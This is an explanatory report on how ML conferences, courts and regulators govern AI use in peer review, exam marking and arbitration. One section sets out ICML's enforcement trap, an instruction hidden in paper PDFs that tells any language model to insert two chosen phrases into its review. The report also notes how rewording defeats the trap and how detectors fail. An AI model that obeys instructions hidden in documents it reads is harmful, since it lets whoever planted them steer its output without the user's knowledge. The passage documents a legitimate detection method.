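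A few venues provide AI assistance themselves. AAAI's 2026 conference gave every paper in full review an AI review but left all decisions to people. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* is introducing a grader that assesses only whether papers are sound. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* describes a more modest, voluntary service for language-processing conferences, in which reviewers can paste the weaknesses section of a draft review into a tool and get comments on it.

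### ICML's two policies

In 2025, ICML banned reviewers from using language models. For 2026, it offered a conservative policy that kept the ban and a permissive one that allowed limited help. Kim and colleagues compared these two policies in their trial.

ICML's permissive policy let reviewers give the paper to a model that met its privacy conditions, ask it about unfamiliar concepts, and use it to search for related work and polish the finished review. They could not ask it for a summary, a list of strengths and weaknesses, or questions for the authors. They had to read the whole main text themselves and were responsible for every word they submitted.

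So a reviewer could ask a model what a theorem meant, but presumably not whether its proof contained a mistake. Finding mistakes is one of the things model graders do best, so a rule meant to protect human judgement also denied reviewers help with structural checks. A rule that allowed checks but not judgements would have fit the evidence better, but it would have been harder to enforce, because a model asked to check a proof may also say whether the paper deserves acceptance.

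Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, explain that the organisers chose two policies because researchers disagreed. In a survey of past reviewers, about 40% strongly preferred a complete ban on LLMs in reviewing, and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive policy. About half said they would insist on the ban for their own papers. But only 74 of the 500 people contacted responded, and when authors made the actual choice, they required the ban for 29.4% of main-track papers.

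### How ICML caught reviewers who broke the ban

ICML enforced the ban with a trap that Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, describe:

1. The organisers made a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper.
2. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review.
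3. A reviewer who uploaded the PDF and pasted the model's answer into the review form would usually submit the two phrases too.
4. Software searched the reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was merely reporting it.

The chance that two particular phrases would be drawn for a paper was below one in ten billion. The organisers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging at least one review under the ban.

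ICML flagged 795 reviews for model use and deleted them. They came from 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a model. ICML also removed 51 reviewers from the pool, along with all their reviews, because more than half of their reviews had been flagged. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reviewing because ICML requires each submission to provide one of its authors as a reviewer. ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to those 398, about 2% of all submissions, without considering their merits.

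Agarwal and colleagues stress that they were not judging the quality of the flagged reviews, some of which may have been better than the reviews that replaced them. The offence was breaking an agreement about who would judge the papers, so authors who had asked for human reviewers had a fair complaint even if the AI review was accurate. The penalty was less fair to co-authors, who could lose a paper because of a review they had never seen.

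The trap produced very few false accusations but caught only careless offenders. It was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, and reviewers could defeat it by rewording the model's answer. It flagged about 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban, but in the survey after reviewing ended, more than a fifth of the reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model. Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram's commercial detector, which classed only 52% as human-written for papers under the ban and 37% for papers under the permissive policy. The ban evidently changed some reviewers' behaviour, but authors who asked for human reviews could not count on getting them.

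The permissive policy is even harder to enforce. Kim and colleagues cite a test in which detectors often classed human-written reviews as machine-written when a model had only polished them. Since the policy allowed polishing, a positive result wouldn't show that a reviewer had broken it.

### AI-written reviews at ICLR

ICLR's 2026 conference let reviewers use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran Pangram's newer detector on all the reviews, which ICLR publishes. The detector classed 15,899 of them as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half.

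Pangram sells the detector, so independent checks matter. In Emi's check on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, the detector never classed a fully human review as fully AI-generated. Baumann and colleagues searched the authors' comments on the 2026 papers and found 58 cases in which someone accused a particular reviewer of submitting an AI-generated review. Pangram's detector had classed 50 of the 58 as fully AI-generated and only 2 as fully human. This is good evidence that it detects blatant cases, because those are the ones that authors notice, but weaker evidence of how well it detects reviews that a person drafted and a model rewrote.

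*Sem-Detect* (2026) tests a second detector on about 600 of the conference's papers, and the two detectors disagree most about that middle group.

| Class | Pangram's detector | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 24% | 5% |
| Human text refined by a model | 32% | 61% |
| Human | 44% | 34% |

The true shares are unknown. Both detectors estimated AI involvement in more than half of reviews, so it was probably common, but the share of reviewers who handed over the whole job could be anywhere from about one in twenty to one in four. The difference matters under ICLR's policy because a reviewer who had a model improve her wording only had to disclose it, while one who submitted a model's opinion as her own may have broken the code of ethics.

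ICLR used detectors only to flag suspicious reviews. Area chairs, who oversee the reviews for a group of papers, then had to check the flagged reviews for signs of poor quality, such as false claims or invented references. Reviewers who submitted poor reviews could have their own papers rejected. This check protects reviewers from a detector's mistakes, but a fluent AI review with no obvious falsehoods could easily get through.

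ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, the rule for the 2027 conference, requires a reviewer who uses a model for any part of a review to also submit her original assessment, written without AI, and her exchanges with the model. The paper's authors don't see the original, but the senior organisers can compare it with the final review. A substantial mismatch counts as misrepresentation, and so does having a model write the original. In either case, the conference may reject every paper the reviewer has submitted.

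This rule is better than a plain duty to disclose because it requires evidence that the reviewer formed her own judgement. She also has to write that judgement down before a model can influence the final version. A cheat can still ask a model for a rough, badly punctuated "original", and ICLR would then be relying on detectors again.

### The NeurIPS experiment

The NeurIPS handbook for 2026 forbids reviewers from sharing submissions with "unsanctioned LLMs". It also forbids them from passing a review to another person, such as a student, even if the reviewer checks the result. As a last resort, the organisers can reject a grossly negligent reviewer's own papers.

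NeurIPS allows one exception, an experiment that randomly assigns each participating reviewer's papers to one of three conditions. In the first, the reviewer works without a language model. In the second, she can talk to one through the conference's reviewing site with little guidance. In the third, the site guides the conversation. Both the reviewer and the paper's authors must agree to take part. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which condition produced them.

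The conference records everything reviewers type and the model returns, with names replaced by random codes. The ICML trial had no such record and had to rely on what reviewers admitted. The logs could show whether reviewers mostly ask for explanations or for a verdict.

The area chairs' ratings will be harder to interpret, since people tend to rate longer reviews more highly. The participants are also volunteers who know the conference is recording them, so they may delegate less than a reviewer working alone with ChatGPT.

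### When a signature is not enough

A conference can punish a reviewer who lets a model judge for her. The law addresses the same problem from the perspective of the person being judged, and the test is whether a human actually made the decision or was only nominally responsible for it.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions made with explicit consent, necessary for a contract or authorised by law. If an organisation relies on consent or a contract, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Official guidance lists access to education as an example of a significant effect, so a final exam mark could well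 qualify, though it is much less certain that a rejected paper would.

Under the European data-protection authorities' guidance, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 merely by having an employee approve each result. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this reasoning to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than symbolic.

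The Court of Justice of the European Union went further that year in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had scored a woman's creditworthiness, and a bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could say it had only calculated a number, and the bank could say it didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

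Suppose an exam board has a grader mark 10,000 essays, and an examiner approves 200 marks an hour. She has 18 seconds per essay, which isn't enough to read one, so the board would struggle to show that she had considered the essays. If she changed no marks, that alone wouldn't prove she hadn't, because the marks might all be right. The SCHUFA reasoning suggests that the grader's mark was the real decision, but SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, and a court might reason differently about a grader and an examiner within one board. The UK, which has its own version of the GDPR, now defines a solely automated decision in statute as one without meaningful human involvement.

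The EU's AI Act sets requirements for the system as well as the decision. It classes AI as high-risk when it is intended to evaluate learning outcomes, or to help a judge research the facts and law and apply the law to a case. The second category also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. Peer review isn't on the list, though an AI grader that scored researchers' papers for hiring decisions might fall under the separate entry for recruitment.

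Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse a result. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The Act does not require a person to read every essay, and it requires two people to confirm a result only in certain uses of biometric identification. An exam board could therefore comply without a full second marking, but not by appointing an overseer who lacks the time or power to change a mark.

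The Act also exempts some systems in these fields if they don't pose a significant risk or profile people. These include systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, or prepare material for a human assessment. Software that checks whether an examiner added up the marks correctly would probably be exempt, but a grader that proposes the marks probably wouldn't.

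These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but a law amending the Act entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as education and justice, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies.

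### Exams and arbitration

Ofqual, England's exams regulator, said in a 2024 policy paper that using AI as the sole marker of students' work did not comply with its regulations, and pointed to the risks of bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. It did not rule out AI as an aid to human markers. Ofqual can fine an exam board up to 10% of its turnover for breaking its rules.

Texas, unlike Ofqual, allows a machine's score to stand without human review. Since December 2023, the state has used an automated scoring engine for written answers in its school tests, known as STAAR. People rescore about a quarter of the answers, including those where the engine has low confidence or the answer is unusual. The engine's score stands for the rest, though parents can pay to have a test rescored and get the fee back if the score changes. The Texas Education Agency distinguishes its engine from generative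 AI such as ChatGPT. The engine was trained on a few thousand answers that people had scored, and it can only score answers.

The Texas rules combine two of the triggers for human review, low confidence and appeals, and have the weaknesses of both. A high-confidence mistake in a pupil's favour would probably go uncorrected, and a fee discourages poorer families from appealing even if they would get it back.

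In the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator process, a human arbitrator decides the award, working from the AI's draft. If he signed the draft without reading it, the losing party might argue in court that he had not exercised the powers the parties gave him, but it would first need evidence of how he had worked. A record of the time he spent and the changes he made would help settle the question, much as ICLR's original assessments are meant to do for reviewers.

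| Rule or institution | What AI may do | What a person must do | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026, conservative policy | Nothing | Read the paper and write the review unaided | Deleted reviews and rejection of the reviewer's own papers |
| ICML 2026, permissive policy | Explain concepts, find related work, polish text | Form and write down the judgement | Rejection of the reviewer's own papers |
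| ICLR 2027 | Help with a review, if disclosed | Write an original assessment without AI | Rejection of all the reviewer's papers |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Assist reviewers in the experiment | Do the review personally | Rejection of the reviewer's papers for gross negligence |
| US National Institutes of Health | Nothing in the critique | Analyse the application and write the critique | Removal as a reviewer |
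| GDPR, Article 22 | Make significant decisions alone only under an exception | Have real influence, or step in on request where an exception requires it | Fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Evaluate students or assist judges as a high-risk system | Oversee it with the competence and authority to override it | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
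| Ofqual | Support marking, but not as the sole marker | Take part in the marking | Fines of up to 10% of the exam board's turnover |
| Texas school tests | Score most written answers alone | Score about a quarter again, and rescore on request | A wrong score can change on appeal |
| AAA's AI Arbitrator | Analyse the case and draft the award | Review, revise and issue the award | A court might set the award aside |
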